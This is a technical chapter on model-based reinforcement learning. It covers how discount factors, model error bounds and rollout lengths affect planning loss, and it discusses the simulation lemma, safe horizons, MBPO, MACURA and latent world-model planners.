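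Later experiments by Rathnam and colleagues gave clearer results. The experiments compared a lower discount factor with a uniform prior of fixed size and with the remedy, using 5,000 data sets in each of three environments and assuming that the agent knew the rewards. Each starting state and action was chosen at random, so the number of observations varied between actions only by chance. The first environment was the set of random ten-state problems from Jiang and colleagues. The second, River Swim, has six states in a row. Moving left always succeeds and leads towards a small reward, while swimming right against the current often fails but leads towards a large one. The third was a 4×4 grid like the one in Amit and colleagues' experiments.

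The fixed-size prior had a clearly lower loss than the lower discount factor in the random problems and River Swim, over a range of strengths, and about the same loss in the grid. Without any tuning, the remedy did better than the lower discount factor and came close to the best fixed-size prior or beat it. The choice of method and strength mattered most in River Swim, where losses ranged from about 6 to 30. Losses ranged only from roughly 2.4 to 2.9 in the random problems and from roughly 36 to 39 in the grid.

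Rathnam and colleagues found the same ordering in 2023 with a problem made of two joined loops instead of the grid. They also checked the equivalence directly, and when every action had the same number of observations, the lower discount factor and the uniform prior had identical losses at every strength. The prior's advantage therefore comes from differences in how much data each action has. The theory predicts the largest gap when the data are highly skewed, but none of these tests used data as skewed as real records often are.

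River Swim also shows a drawback of using one distribution for all actions. Mixing the same jump into two actions multiplies the total variation distance between their next-state distributions by 1−ε, so the agent plans as if its choices mattered less than they do. Rathnam and colleagues tried a prior that someone who knew the river might choose, in which one action always moves the agent left and the other always right. This prior gave a lower loss than both the uniform prior and the lower discount factor.

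Arumugam and colleagues' method, which plans as if the agent sometimes acts at random, changes the model differently. If rewards depend only on the state, it mixes each action's outcomes with the average outcome of all the actions in that state. The invented observations then fit the layout of the environment, so an agent in one corner doesn't plan for a jump to the opposite corner. Rathnam and colleagues expected this method to do best beside the cliff, where one random step could be disastrous. It did when the data came from random actions, but with other data the order of the methods reversed.

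The largest test used a simulator of low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour, built from patient data. Each month the agent decides whether to give a chemotherapy drug, and its reward is the reduction in tumour size minus a penalty for treating. The simulator has 256 states, made by dividing each of four measurements into quarters. The lower discount factor and the fixed-size prior performed similarly across many versions of the simulator. Both did much worse at badly chosen strengths, with losses ranging from about 240 to 300, while the remedy came close to the lowest loss without tuning. The experiment supports using the remedy to avoid choosing a strength, but it doesn't show that a lower discount factor is worse than an ordinary prior.

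Rathnam and colleagues extended the remedy to a version of River Swim with continuous states, predicting the next state by averaging over nearby observations. Setting ε separately for each state and action gave a lower loss than any single value, including zero. They acknowledge that an accurate model does not guarantee a good policy. In River Swim, a model that greatly overestimates the chance of swimming right still leads to the correct policy, but one that underestimates it by less can make the agent drift left.

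### Learning without a model

Many agents learn values directly from experience, with no model to alter. In temporal-difference learning, the agent keeps an estimate V(s) for each state. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, it changes the estimate by

α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where α is the learning rate. Amit and colleagues prove that lowering the discount factor from γ_eval to γ in this rule is the same as keeping γ_eval and adding the penalty

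λV(s)², where λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ),

provided the designer also multiplies the rewards by γ_eval/γ and the learning rate by γ/γ_eval.

We can check this term by term. The penalty subtracts 2λV(s) inside the brackets, so V(s) is now multiplied by 1 + 2λ, which equals γ_eval/γ. The rescaling multiplies the reward by the same factor. The next state's value is multiplied by γ_eval, which is γ times γ_eval/γ. Everything in the brackets is therefore γ_eval/γ times as large as in the original rule, and the smaller learning rate cancels this exactly. When γ is 0.9 and γ_eval is 0.99, λ is 0.05, the rewards are 10% larger and the learning rate is about 9% smaller.

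The penalty discourages large estimates, so an error in one state has less effect on the states that lead to it. States that appear more often in the data are penalized more often, but they are also corrected by real experience more often. The balance between data and penalty is therefore the same in every state the agent has visited, just as the 9.1% weight was the same for every action.

Amit and colleagues compared the penalty implied by a lower discount factor with an ordinary L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the value function's parameters. The two are the same apart from their scale if the agent stores one value per state and the data cover all states equally. Both improved value estimates by similar amounts in the grid experiments.

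The comparison gave mixed results on simulated robots, where neural networks estimate the values. Amit and colleagues trained 20 agents for each setting and tested each one on 1,000 episodes. With 200,000 steps of experience, a lower discount factor helped more than the L2 penalty on a running robot (HalfCheetah) and a four-legged one (Ant). The L2 penalty helped more with less experience (25,000 steps for the running robot and 50,000 for a hopping one). They leave open why the two methods differ when a network estimates the values.

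Rathnam and colleagues describe lowering the discount factor as a change to the planner's update. If a planner at γ_eval replaces the value of each next state with 1−ε times that value plus ε times a constant, it has the same optimal policy as a planner at (1−ε)γ_eval, whatever the constant is. For example, if two next states are worth 40 and 60 and ε is 0.091, a constant of 50 changes their values to 40.9 and 59.1, while a constant of 0 changes them to 36.4 and 54.5. Either way, the difference shrinks from 20 to 18.2, and of the two values, only their difference affects the planner's choice.

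Rathnam and colleagues also derive how much value the lower discount factor leaves out. For any policy, the missing amount is

(γ_eval − γ) × (V(s₁) + γV(s₂) + γ²V(s₃) + …),

on average, where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent visits next and V is their value at γ_eval. It is largest for states that soon lead to valuable ones. In the machine problem, planning at 0.9 instead of 0.99 leaves out 45 of the old machine's value of 50, and 53.5 of the 57.1 that replacing it is worth. The extra 8.5 is more than the 7.1 by which replacing the machine is better, so the planner keeps the old one.

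Setting a separate ε for each action did not work without a model. Rathnam and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the ε that minimizes the error in each action's estimated value, and both did worse than the model-based remedy and a single ε for all actions. This was partly because the agent had to calculate ε from its own poor value estimates, but both methods still did worse when it used the true values.

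The deeper reason is that minimizing the error of each value separately can erase the ranking of the actions. Suppose two actions are truly worth 10 and 9, the agent estimates them at 16 and 14, and the average over all states is 12. Moving each estimate toward the average reduces its error most if it moves all the way, but then both estimates are 12 and the agent can no longer tell which action is better. In River Swim, the model-free methods caught up with the model-based ones as the data grew from 2 to 17 trajectories of 20 steps. By the time the model-free methods did well, the agent had enough data to need no correction.

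## How long a horizon does a given model error allow?

Given a limit on the model's one-step error, the simulation lemma limits how wrong the model can be about the value of any policy. This second limit grows with the horizon, so a designer who decides how large an error in value is acceptable can calculate the longest horizon that keeps the error within that amount.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original lemma for an agent that explores an unknown environment and must decide when it has tried an action often enough to trust its model. Suppose there are N states, rewards are at most 1, and T is the number of steps after which discounting makes the remaining reward negligible. If every estimated reward and transition probability is within roughly (ε/(NT²))² of the truth, the model's value for any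 policy is within ε of the true value. The number of trials that guarantees this accuracy grows with the eighth power of T, so doubling the horizon takes 256 times as much data. In later guarantees for certainty-equivalence planning, the data required grows with the cube of the horizon, so doubling the horizon takes only eight times as much.

Researchers now usually measure the error of each action by total variation distance. Let δ be the largest distance for any action in any state, and suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. In the usual form of the lemma, no policy's value in the model differs from its true value by more than

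γδ/(1−γ)² = h(h−1)δ,

where h is the effective horizon.

The horizon h is squared because an error can enter at any of about h steps, and each one can affect about h later rewards. At each step the model can misplace up to δ of the probability, so after t steps its predicted distribution over states can be wrong by up to tδ, and so can the expected reward at that step. With discounting, these errors can total δ(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …), which equals γδ/(1−γ)².

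### A tighter version

The usual form of the bound overestimates the error at long horizons. It uses tδ for the probability the model has misplaced by step t, but tδ exceeds 1 after 1/δ steps, and a probability can't. At δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 1,000, the bound is 9,990, although no policy can be worth more than 1,000.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking the overlap, which is the probability that the two distributions share. One step preserves at least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1−δ)ᵗ remains. The shared part earns the same reward in the model as in the true environment, and the rest can differ by at most 1 per unit of probability. The value error is therefore at most the sum of γᵗ(1 − (1−δ)ᵗ) over all steps, which is

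B = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)) = γδ / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ))).

The table compares the two forms at δ = 0.01. The effective horizon is also the largest value that any policy can have.

| Effective horizon | Usual bound | Tight bound | Tight bound as a share of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 30 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 22% |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 91% |

The tight bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon while the horizon is well below 1/δ, and in proportion to the horizon once it is well above. Going from 10 to 30 steps multiplies the bound by about eight, close to the nine that a square would give. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps multiplies it by only 18.

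Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches the bound exactly. In the true environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, the agent moves with probability δ at each step to a state that gives no reward and that it can't leave. This error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−δ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the discount factor falls to about 0.98, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50.

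The lemma compares one policy in two models, but a designer cares about the policy that the planner picks. As in the proof of Theorem 2, that policy is worse than the best one by at most 2B, twice the error in value.

### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proved that nearly all wrong models misrank some policies, and it uses the tight bound to limit how badly they do so. It calls a model ε-exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that π is better by more than ε in the true environment and π′ is better by more than ε in the model. The two gaps then add up to more than 2ε. Their sum also equals the model's underestimate of π plus its overestimate of π′, which is at most 2B. So if B is no larger than ε, the model can't be ε-exploitable.

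The longest horizon with this guarantee is the one at which B equals ε. In terms of h, B is h(h−1)δ/(1 + (h−1)δ), so the condition is

h(h−1)δ = ε(1 + (h−1)δ), or h² − (1+ε)h + ε − ε/δ = 0.

The positive root is the safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = [ (1+ε) + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

For ε = 1 this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a rule of thumb, √(ε/δ), which is always at least (1+ε)/2 steps shorter than the safe horizon. The table shows both for ε = 1.

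| One-step error δ | Safe horizon | Rule of thumb | Discount factor at the safe horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 100 | 0.99 |

A model that is ten times as accurate allows a horizon only about three times as long, partly because the allowed error ε stays at 1 while the largest possible value grows with the horizon. An error of 1 is 9% of that value at a horizon of 11, but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the designer instead accepts an error of 10% of the largest possible value, the condition becomes h ≤ 1 + 0.111/δ. The horizon can then be 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and 112 at δ = 0.001, so it grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

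Any longer horizon would be unsafe for some problems. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step, one action keeps the agent there, and another moves it with probability δ to a state where it never gets any reward again. If the model swaps the two actions, the planner chooses the dangerous one. At δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the dangerous action is worth 10 and the safe one 11, so the mistake loses exactly 1 in value. At a horizon of 100, it loses 49.7.

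In most problems, inversions don't reach the theorem's limit. In the three-state problem described earlier, the theorem limits inversions to 8.52 for the model with an error of 0.64 and 8.79 for the model with an error of 0.81. The largest actual inversions were 4.35 and 0.66. The rule of thumb gives limits of 64 and 81, well above the largest possible value of 10.

The theorem's safe horizon is also shorter than it needs to be in the stay-or-gamble problem. If the true p is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.6, δ is 0.4. Rewards in this problem range from 0 to 2, so ε = 1 on the theorem's scale corresponds to a value of 2 here, and the theorem gives a safe horizon of 2.6 steps. Under the model, gambling has a higher value than staying only when the horizon exceeds six steps, and the difference exceeds 2 only when the horizon exceeds 16.

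### Small inversions can hide large losses

A planner that stays within the safe horizon loses at most 2ε, measured at the discount factor it plans with, because B is at most ε. The absence of ε-exploitation would not be enough to guarantee this bound. ε-exploitation requires both gaps to be large, so a model free of it can still slightly favor a much worse policy, and the planner would then choose that policy.

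For example, suppose the agent is in the state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.99. In the true environment, action A never drops the agent and action B drops it 10% of the time, so always choosing A is worth 100 and always choosing B is worth 9.2. In the model, A drops the agent 5.1% of the time and B drops it 5% of the time, so they are worth 16.5 and 16.8. The difference is less than 0.3, so the model isn't 0.3-exploitable. The planner still chooses B, which is worth 90.8 less than A in the true environment.

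With an error of 0.051 and ε = 0.3, the safe horizon is about three steps, which would have ruled out this plan because the planner was using 100. But a designer who tested the model only for large inversions would have found none and learned little about the planner's loss.

### Planning short for a long task

The safe-horizon theorem uses the same discount factor for planning and for evaluating the plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* presents the theorem as agreeing with and extending the 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues that scarce data call for a shorter planning horizon. But Jiang and colleagues evaluated short-horizon plans over the full horizon. The theorem shows that a wrong model does less harm when the problem itself has a short horizon, but not how well a short-horizon plan performs in a problem with a long horizon.

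With an exact model (δ = 0), every horizon counts as safe for any ε. But in the stay-or-gamble problem with a true p of 0.6, a planner with an exact model and a discount factor of 0.8 still loses 18.8 when the evaluation discount factor is 0.99.

To cover a long task, we have to add the cost of stopping short. Jiang and colleagues bounded it by H − h, where H now stands for the effective horizon of the evaluation discount factor. The full bound on the planning loss is then

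(H − h) + 2h(h−1)δ/(1 + (h−1)δ).

The table applies it to a task with H = 100, where the largest possible loss is 100.

| One-step error δ | Planning horizon h | Cost of the short horizon | Cost of the wrong model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 (safe horizon) | 89 | 2 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 42 | 58 | 24.4 | 82.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 (safe horizon) | 67.4 | 2 | 69.4 |
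| 0.001 | 100 | 0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

At δ = 0.01, the bound is lowest at a horizon of 42, almost four times the safe horizon. At δ = 0.001, it is lowest at the full horizon, and planning only to the safe horizon raises the bound from 18 to 69. When δ is small, the bound is lowest at about 0.41/δ steps, or at the full horizon if that is shorter. The usual form of the simulation lemma would put this minimum at about 0.25/δ, so the tighter form supports longer planning.

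These totals are worst cases. When the states have similar values, as in the machine problem, the 2016 bound by Jiang and colleagues limits the loss from a short horizon to far less than H − h. A designer who knows that the values are similar could justify a shorter horizon than the one in this table. Without such knowledge, the safe horizon justifies a short plan only when the task itself is short.

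### The worst-case error

All these formulas use δ, which must bound the model's error for every action in every state. A model that is accurate almost everywhere but confidently wrong about one wall in a maze has a δ of 1, which gives a safe horizon of two steps for ε = 1. The theorem requires the maximum error, so we can't substitute an average such as the 2.8% error rate of RENEW's corrected 10×10 mazes, which would give a safe horizon of seven steps.

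An agent can't measure δ either, because that requires the true probabilities, so it can only estimate how far off its own frequencies are likely to be. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. After 2,500 trials, the estimated probability is typically off by 0.01, and after 250,000, by 0.001. The safe horizon grows with the square root of 1/δ, so doubling it means cutting δ to a quarter. Since δ shrinks with the square root of the data, that takes about 16 times as much data. In Theorem 2 of Jiang and colleagues, doubling the best horizon took four times as much. For an action the agent has never tried, the estimate may be off by any amount up to 1.

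Kearns and Singh dealt with untried actions by limiting what the model covers. Their agent treats a state as known only after it has tried every action there often enough. It merges all the other states into a single state with no reward and no exit. The lemma then applies to the reduced model, where every remaining estimate is accurate. They prove that planning in this model yields either a policy nearly as good as the best one over T steps, or a policy with a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state, where the agent can learn more. The agent can therefore plan over the full T steps without an accurate model of everything, but it needs far too many trials for most applications.

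The horizon can also vary with the error. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets each state's horizon according to the largest cumulative model error around it, so one badly modelled region doesn't shorten planning everywhere. The agent has to learn those errors from experience, so the horizons are estimates and don't carry the theorem's guarantee.

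### Errors measured as distances

Total variation distance is a poor measure of model error when states are continuous. Suppose a robot arm always moves to an exact position, and the model predicts an exact position one millimetre away. The two distributions have no outcome in common, so δ is 1, although the prediction may be accurate enough for practical use. The safe-horizon theorem covers only problems with finitely many states.

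For such models, researchers bound how far the predicted state drifts from the true one over a rollout, a sequence of steps simulated in the model. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) sets out the standard argument. Let e be the largest one-step prediction error. Let L be a number such that two starting states a certain distance apart lead to predictions at most L times as far apart. At each step the model multiplies the existing drift by at most L and adds at most e. After K steps the drift is at most

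e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹).

After 50 steps this is about 10e if L is 0.9, 50e if L is 1, and 1,164e if L is 1.1. The one-step error is the same in all three cases, so a model's one-step accuracy is a poor guide to how far ahead one can plan with it.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) extends a bound of this kind to planning loss. The models it studies predict networks of connected agents and tools, in which an error at one node can spread to its neighbours. Each step of a rollout multiplies the error by a growth factor, while the discount factor reduces its weight. If the product of the two factors is above 1, the bound grows faster than linearly with rollout length. With a growth factor of 1.1, the error term stays bounded for any rollout length if the discount factor is below about 0.91, which corresponds to an effective horizon of less than about 11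 steps. Lowering the discount factor therefore limits the error term, but in this bound the plan is again judged with that same discount factor.

In Song and Cai's measurements, errors usually grew much less than the bound allowed. With fixed network connections, the average estimated growth factor ranged from 8.7 to 225 across network shapes, which would allow errors to explode within a few steps. Yet in five of the six types of model, the median prediction error was lower after 48 steps than after one. Small disturbances added to the simulated states also died out, which suggests that the real growth factor was below 1. The medians don't reflect some failures, though, and all three runs on one network shape diverged. Planning loss was also much larger over 32 steps than over one, but that would happen even with a constant error at each step, because more steps contribute to the total.

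Other learned models do show the growth that the formula permits. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested four models on simulated physical tasks. MoSim's error was relatively low over short rollouts but grew exponentially as they lengthened, while the errors of the other three changed much less. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell in longer rollouts, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

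## Do shorter rollouts help when the model is a neural network?

Many systems that plan with neural networks simulate only a few steps ahead, even in tasks that last hundreds of steps. This resembles planning with a lower discount factor, but it has a different effect if the system estimates the rewards that come after the simulation stops.

### Three lengths

The rollout length is the number of steps the agent simulates in its model. The effective horizon depends only on the discount factor. The task length is the number of steps the agent needs to reach its goal, or the number in an episode. A designer can change the rollout length without changing the other two.

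*HaM-World* (2026) presents a world model, meaning a learned model of an environment, for simulated robots. Its planner simulates only 6 steps, although episodes last 200 or 500 steps and the discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. If every step gave the same reward, those 6 steps would contain only about 6% of the discounted total. Other systems also simulate much less than the whole task. For example, DreamerV3, which trains its policy on simulated experience, normally simulates 15 steps.

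A planner that looks six steps ahead and ignores later rewards acts much like one with a low guidance discount factor. But most systems with short rollouts add an estimate of those later rewards.

### What a terminal value adds

That estimate is the terminal value. A planner that simulates H steps scores a sequence of actions by

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_(H−1) + γᴴV(s_H),

where the r terms are the rewards the model predicts, s_H is the last simulated state, and V is a learned estimate of all later reward from that state. To find a good sequence, the planner in *HaM-World* draws 128 candidates at random, draws the next set around the 16 best, and repeats this for six rounds. It then takes the first action, observes the real result and plans again.

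In the earlier machine problem, the old machine earns 0.5 per step and the new one earns 0.6 per step after five steps without production. With an exact model and a discount factor of 0.99, a planner without a terminal value has to simulate 35 steps before replacing the machine scores higher than keeping it. With a terminal value, five steps are enough. Keeping the old machine earns 2.45 during those five steps, while replacing it earns nothing. But at the end of the rollout, the new machine is worth 60 and the old one is worth 50, assuming the factory would keep using it. After discounting, the totals are 57.1 for replacing and 50 for keeping. The planner would still choose correctly if its estimate of the new machine's value were up to 12% too low.

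The short rollout works here because the planner gets the distant rewards from V instead of from the model, but this exposes it to errors in V. An error of e in the terminal value changes the score by γᴴe, which is 94% of e after 6 steps at γ = 0.99 and 37% after 100 steps. Lengthening the rollout reduces the effect of errors in V but gives the model's errors more steps to build up. The best length depends on whether the model or V is less accurate.

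### Short rollouts from real states

A system can also use its model to produce training data for a policy, as in the Dyna design. The best-known method of this kind is model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). Earlier methods often started each rollout from the beginning of the task, so an agent had to simulate 500 steps to learn about step 500. Because errors compound over long rollouts, researchers often tested those methods on shortened versions of the standard tasks.

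MBPO instead starts its rollouts from states the agent has really visited, wherever in the task they occurred. It repeats four steps:

1. Train several neural networks on all the real transitions collected so far. Each network predicts a probability distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Act in the real environment with the current policy and store the transitions.
3. Pick stored states at random and simulate k steps from each with the current policy, using a randomly chosen network at every step.
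4. Update the policy on the simulated transitions.

For the last step, MBPO uses soft actor-critic, a standard method that learns a policy and a value estimate together. The value estimate covers the rewards beyond each simulated step, as the terminal value does for a planner. In a planner, k sets how many predicted rewards the score adds up before using V, but in MBPO every simulated step is a separate training example with its own value estimate at the end, so k limits how far the training data can move from states the agent has really visited.

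Janner and colleagues derived a bound on how much worse a policy can do in the real environment than in the branched rollouts. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data. Let ε_m be the model's error on the collected data, and h the effective horizon. If rewards are at most 1, the bound simplifies to

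2[ γᵏh²ε_π + 2hε_π + kh(ε_m + 2ε_π) ].

Adding one more simulated step reduces the first term inside the brackets by γᵏhε_π, because the training data then reflect the new policy more closely. It raises the last term by h(ε_m + 2ε_π), which is always more than twice as much. The bound is therefore lowest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

Janner and colleagues considered this too pessimistic. The bound assumes that the model's error rises by 2ε_π when the policy changes by ε_π, whatever the model has learned. They tested this by training a model on one policy's data, continuing to improve the policy, and measuring the model's error on each new version. The error did rise as the policy changed, but it rose more slowly for models trained on more data. If we can measure the error on the current policy's own states, ε_m′, the bound becomes

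2[ γᵏh²ε_π + khε_m′ ].

Another rollout step now lowers the bound as long as γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m′. Using the model helps only if its error, ε_m′, is smaller than the change in the policy, ε_π. If γ is 0.99 and ε_π is 0.1, the best rollout length is 11 steps when ε_m′ is 0.09, 69 steps when it is 0.05, and zero when it is 0.1 or more.

The bound is too loose for these lengths to be usable in practice. In the example with 69 steps, it allows a gap of about 1,690 between simulated and real returns, although no policy can be worth more than 100. Janner and colleagues used the bound to justify limited use of the model and then tested short rollouts directly. They report that MBPO needed less real experience than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones. It also worked on long tasks where other model-based methods failed entirely. These results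 support using short rollouts in an agent that keeps collecting real data and learning values from it.

### Stopping where the model is uncertain

MBPO usually lengthens its rollouts on a fixed schedule as training progresses. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) argue that the right schedule is hard to guess in advance, and that a fixed schedule treats the model as equally accurate everywhere. Their method, MACURA, ends each rollout when it enters a region where the model is unreliable.

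MACURA estimates how reliable the model is by comparing the networks' predictions. If an action has a random outcome, such as a coin toss, well-trained networks all predict the same distribution of outcomes, so the rollout can continue. If the networks have seen little data about an action, their predictions tend to differ. MACURA measures the difference between each pair of predicted distributions, averages over the pairs, and stops the rollout when the average exceeds a threshold.

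Frauenknecht and colleagues also prove a bound for rollouts that stay inside a trusted region of states. If the model's one-step error is at most Δ in that region and rewards are at most 1, the simulated and real returns of a rollout of n steps differ by at most

2Δ(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … + nγⁿ⁻¹).

With Δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ten steps, this is about 1.04, in a rollout that can earn at most 9.6. The safe horizon depends on the largest error anywhere, but here an error outside the trusted region doesn't matter if the rollout stops before reaching it.

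MACURA doesn't fully meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the rollout to stop as soon as either the simulated or the real trajectory leaves the region, but the real trajectory is unknown, so MACURA checks only the simulated one. It also treats agreement between the networks as evidence of accuracy, but networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. Still, Frauenknecht and colleagues report substantial gains in data efficiency and performance over leading methods of the same type on MuJoCo, a standard set of simulated robot tasks.

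### When nothing corrects the terminal value

A short rollout reduces the effect of model errors, but it gives no information about what happens after the last step. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that branching greatly reduces the accumulated error in predicted reward. It also shows that if the rollouts are as short as possible and the agent maximizes only the reward within them, the best policy maximizes reward only at the states where the rollouts start, regardless of what happens later.

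A learned value estimate solves this problem only if something keeps it accurate. Suppose an agent learns from a fixed dataset that contains state A but not B or C. One action in A leads to B and then to C, where the agent stays forever, and none of these steps gives any reward. Another action in A earns 0.4 per step forever, which is worth 40 at a discount factor of 0.99. The model is exact, and every rollout starts in A and lasts two steps.

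The rollouts end in C, so no simulated step starts there. The agent uses its estimate for C to update B but never updates C. If the network's initial guess for C is 50, B comes out at 49.5 and A at 49, so the agent prefers the path to C over the action worth 40. Its planning loss is 40, although the model contains no errors. If the rollouts were one step longer, the agent would simulate a step that starts in C, learn that it gives no reward, and repeatedly lower the estimate until it reached zero.

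Sims and colleagues (2024) call this the edge-of-reach problem. They found that offline methods, which learn from recorded data without acting in the environment, fail with truncated rollouts even when they use a perfect model instead of a learned one. The usual penalty for entering uncertain states doesn't help, because a perfect model has no uncertainty to penalize.

MBPO is less exposed to this problem because its agent keeps acting and collecting new data. An agent that wrongly values C will eventually go there, receive no reward, and store C as a possible starting state for later rollouts. The evidence for short branched rollouts therefore doesn't automatically apply to an agent that can't collect new data.

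### Planning toward a distant goal

Recent robot planners often receive their goal as an image and have no reward function or learned value. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) studies planners of this kind. The planners use a model that converts camera images into lists of numbers, called latent states, and predicts how the robot's actions change them. The planner simulates each candidate action sequence and prefers the one whose predicted states come closest to the latent state of the goal image, so closeness to the goal takes the place of a terminal value.

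The researchers first tested how far ahead this score is useful. At points in an expert controller's successful demonstrations, they compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. They counted a target as within range if the planner ranked the expert's actions above at least 90% of the alternatives. With five-step rollouts, the range was five to ten steps, depending on which of five pretrained networks encoded the images. The tasks took the expert 16 to 53 steps.

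A network 81 times as large made more accurate predictions but didn't extend the range. Training the network to predict five steps in a row instead of one extended the range from five steps to ten for the most consistent encoder, but training on up to twenty steps didn't extend it further. Lengthening the planner's rollout to reach the target increased the range to at least twenty steps, the longest distance in that test.

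The planner then controlled a simulated robot arm in 16 tasks, with 20 episodes per task. The table shows how often the planner succeeded when its goal was an image of the finished task.

| Information the planner uses | 5-step rollout | 30-step rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first image, then its own predictions | 23% | 36% |
| A new image after every step | 30% | 52% |

The longer rollout used six times as much computation. When limited to the same computation as the five-step planner, the 30-step planner that received new images still succeeded in 47% of episodes. In this experiment, simulating further ahead helped more than correcting the plan with new images.

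Alrasheed and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was exact, and measured the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. With a five-step rollout, the planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so almost all of the failure at that distance came from the short rollout and how the planner scored its final state.

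Distance to the goal is a poor terminal value because progress can require temporarily moving away from the goal. For example, a robot may have to move its gripper around an object before grasping it. When the goal lies far beyond the rollout, good and bad candidates can also end at similar distances from it, so their scores barely differ.

With a five-step rollout, the planner's success rate rose from 30% to 76% when it aimed at a series of intermediate images, each five steps ahead. However, those images came from an expert's solution to the same episode. Alrasheed and colleagues say that producing such targets without an expert remains an open problem.

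### A better terminal value with the same rollout

The planner can also keep its short rollout and score the last state differently. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, tested this in TwoRoom, a simple environment where an agent moves between two rooms through a door. The planner simulated 25 steps and scored the last state by its squared distance from the goal in latent space. It reached 94% of goals 25 steps away, but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

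The model's predictions were still useful well beyond the length of the rollout. After 75 steps, their error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. The problem was the score, because latent distance rose with real distance only over short ranges, levelled off at about 80 units, and fell slightly after about 120. An agent could therefore improve its score by moving away from a distant goal. In 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals, the agent finished further away than it started.

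Singh replaced the score without retraining the model or lengthening the rollout. One replacement estimated the agent's position from the latent state and measured the straight-line distance to the goal. Another was a small network that learned from recorded episodes how many steps apart two images were. The table shows the results for goals 100 steps away, with 50 episodes in each cell. It covers two checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model), one from a reproduction of the original work and the other from the original authors.

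| Score for the last simulated state | Reproduction's checkpoint | Original checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Straight-line distance between estimated positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps to the goal | 98% | 34% |

The learned number of steps is equivalent to a terminal value. If reaching the goal is the only reward, a state d steps away is worth γᵈ, so the state with the fewest remaining steps also has the highest value. The learned step count did better than straight-line distance on the reproduction's checkpoint because it accounts for the wall. For pairs of states the same distance apart, the step count was about 24% higher when the wall lay between them, while latent distance was about 4% lower.

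On the original checkpoint, the learned score did much worse than straight-line distance. Singh attributes this to the network having learned from real images, while the planner applied it to states predicted by the model, which were much less accurate on this checkpoint. The network's average error was 10.4 steps on real states and 18.0 on predicted ones. Training it on both kinds of state nearly removed this difference, but the planner still reached only the 34% in the table. A good terminal value therefore has to be accurate on the states the model predicts, including the wrong ones.

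The experiment used one environment and four checkpoints, each from a single training run, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also can't show whether longer rollouts would have helped, because the rollout length never changed. It does show that failure on distant goals isn't enough to conclude that a rollout is too short or a model too inaccurate.

Differences in the tasks and models may explain why effective horizons of two or three steps did best in the 2015 experiments but not here. In the random problems used in 2015, the immediate reward was a good guide and the models were very inaccurate. In the robot tasks, a short rollout without a good terminal value gives the planner almost no information about a distant goal. At twenty steps, the planner did hardly better with the exact simulator than with the learned model, so there was little model error for a short rollout to avoid.

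### The best length for a given model

Longer rollouts can be harmful even when the planner has a useful terminal value. *HaM-World* varied the planning length while keeping the trained model and its value estimate fixed. The table shows the total reward per episode on four simulated control tasks.

| Task | 6 steps (default) | Best length found | Reward at best length | Reward at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
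| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

In Finger Spin, where a robot finger keeps an object spinning, lengthening the rollout from 6 to 20 steps cut the reward by 86%. In Cartpole, the longer rollout was slightly better than the default. Planning at 20 steps also took three to five times as long per decision.

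Part of the explanation is how fast the model's errors grow. *HaM-World* compares its model with TD-MPC2, another system that plans with short rollouts and a learned value. The table shows each model's squared error in predicting the latent state after different numbers of steps.

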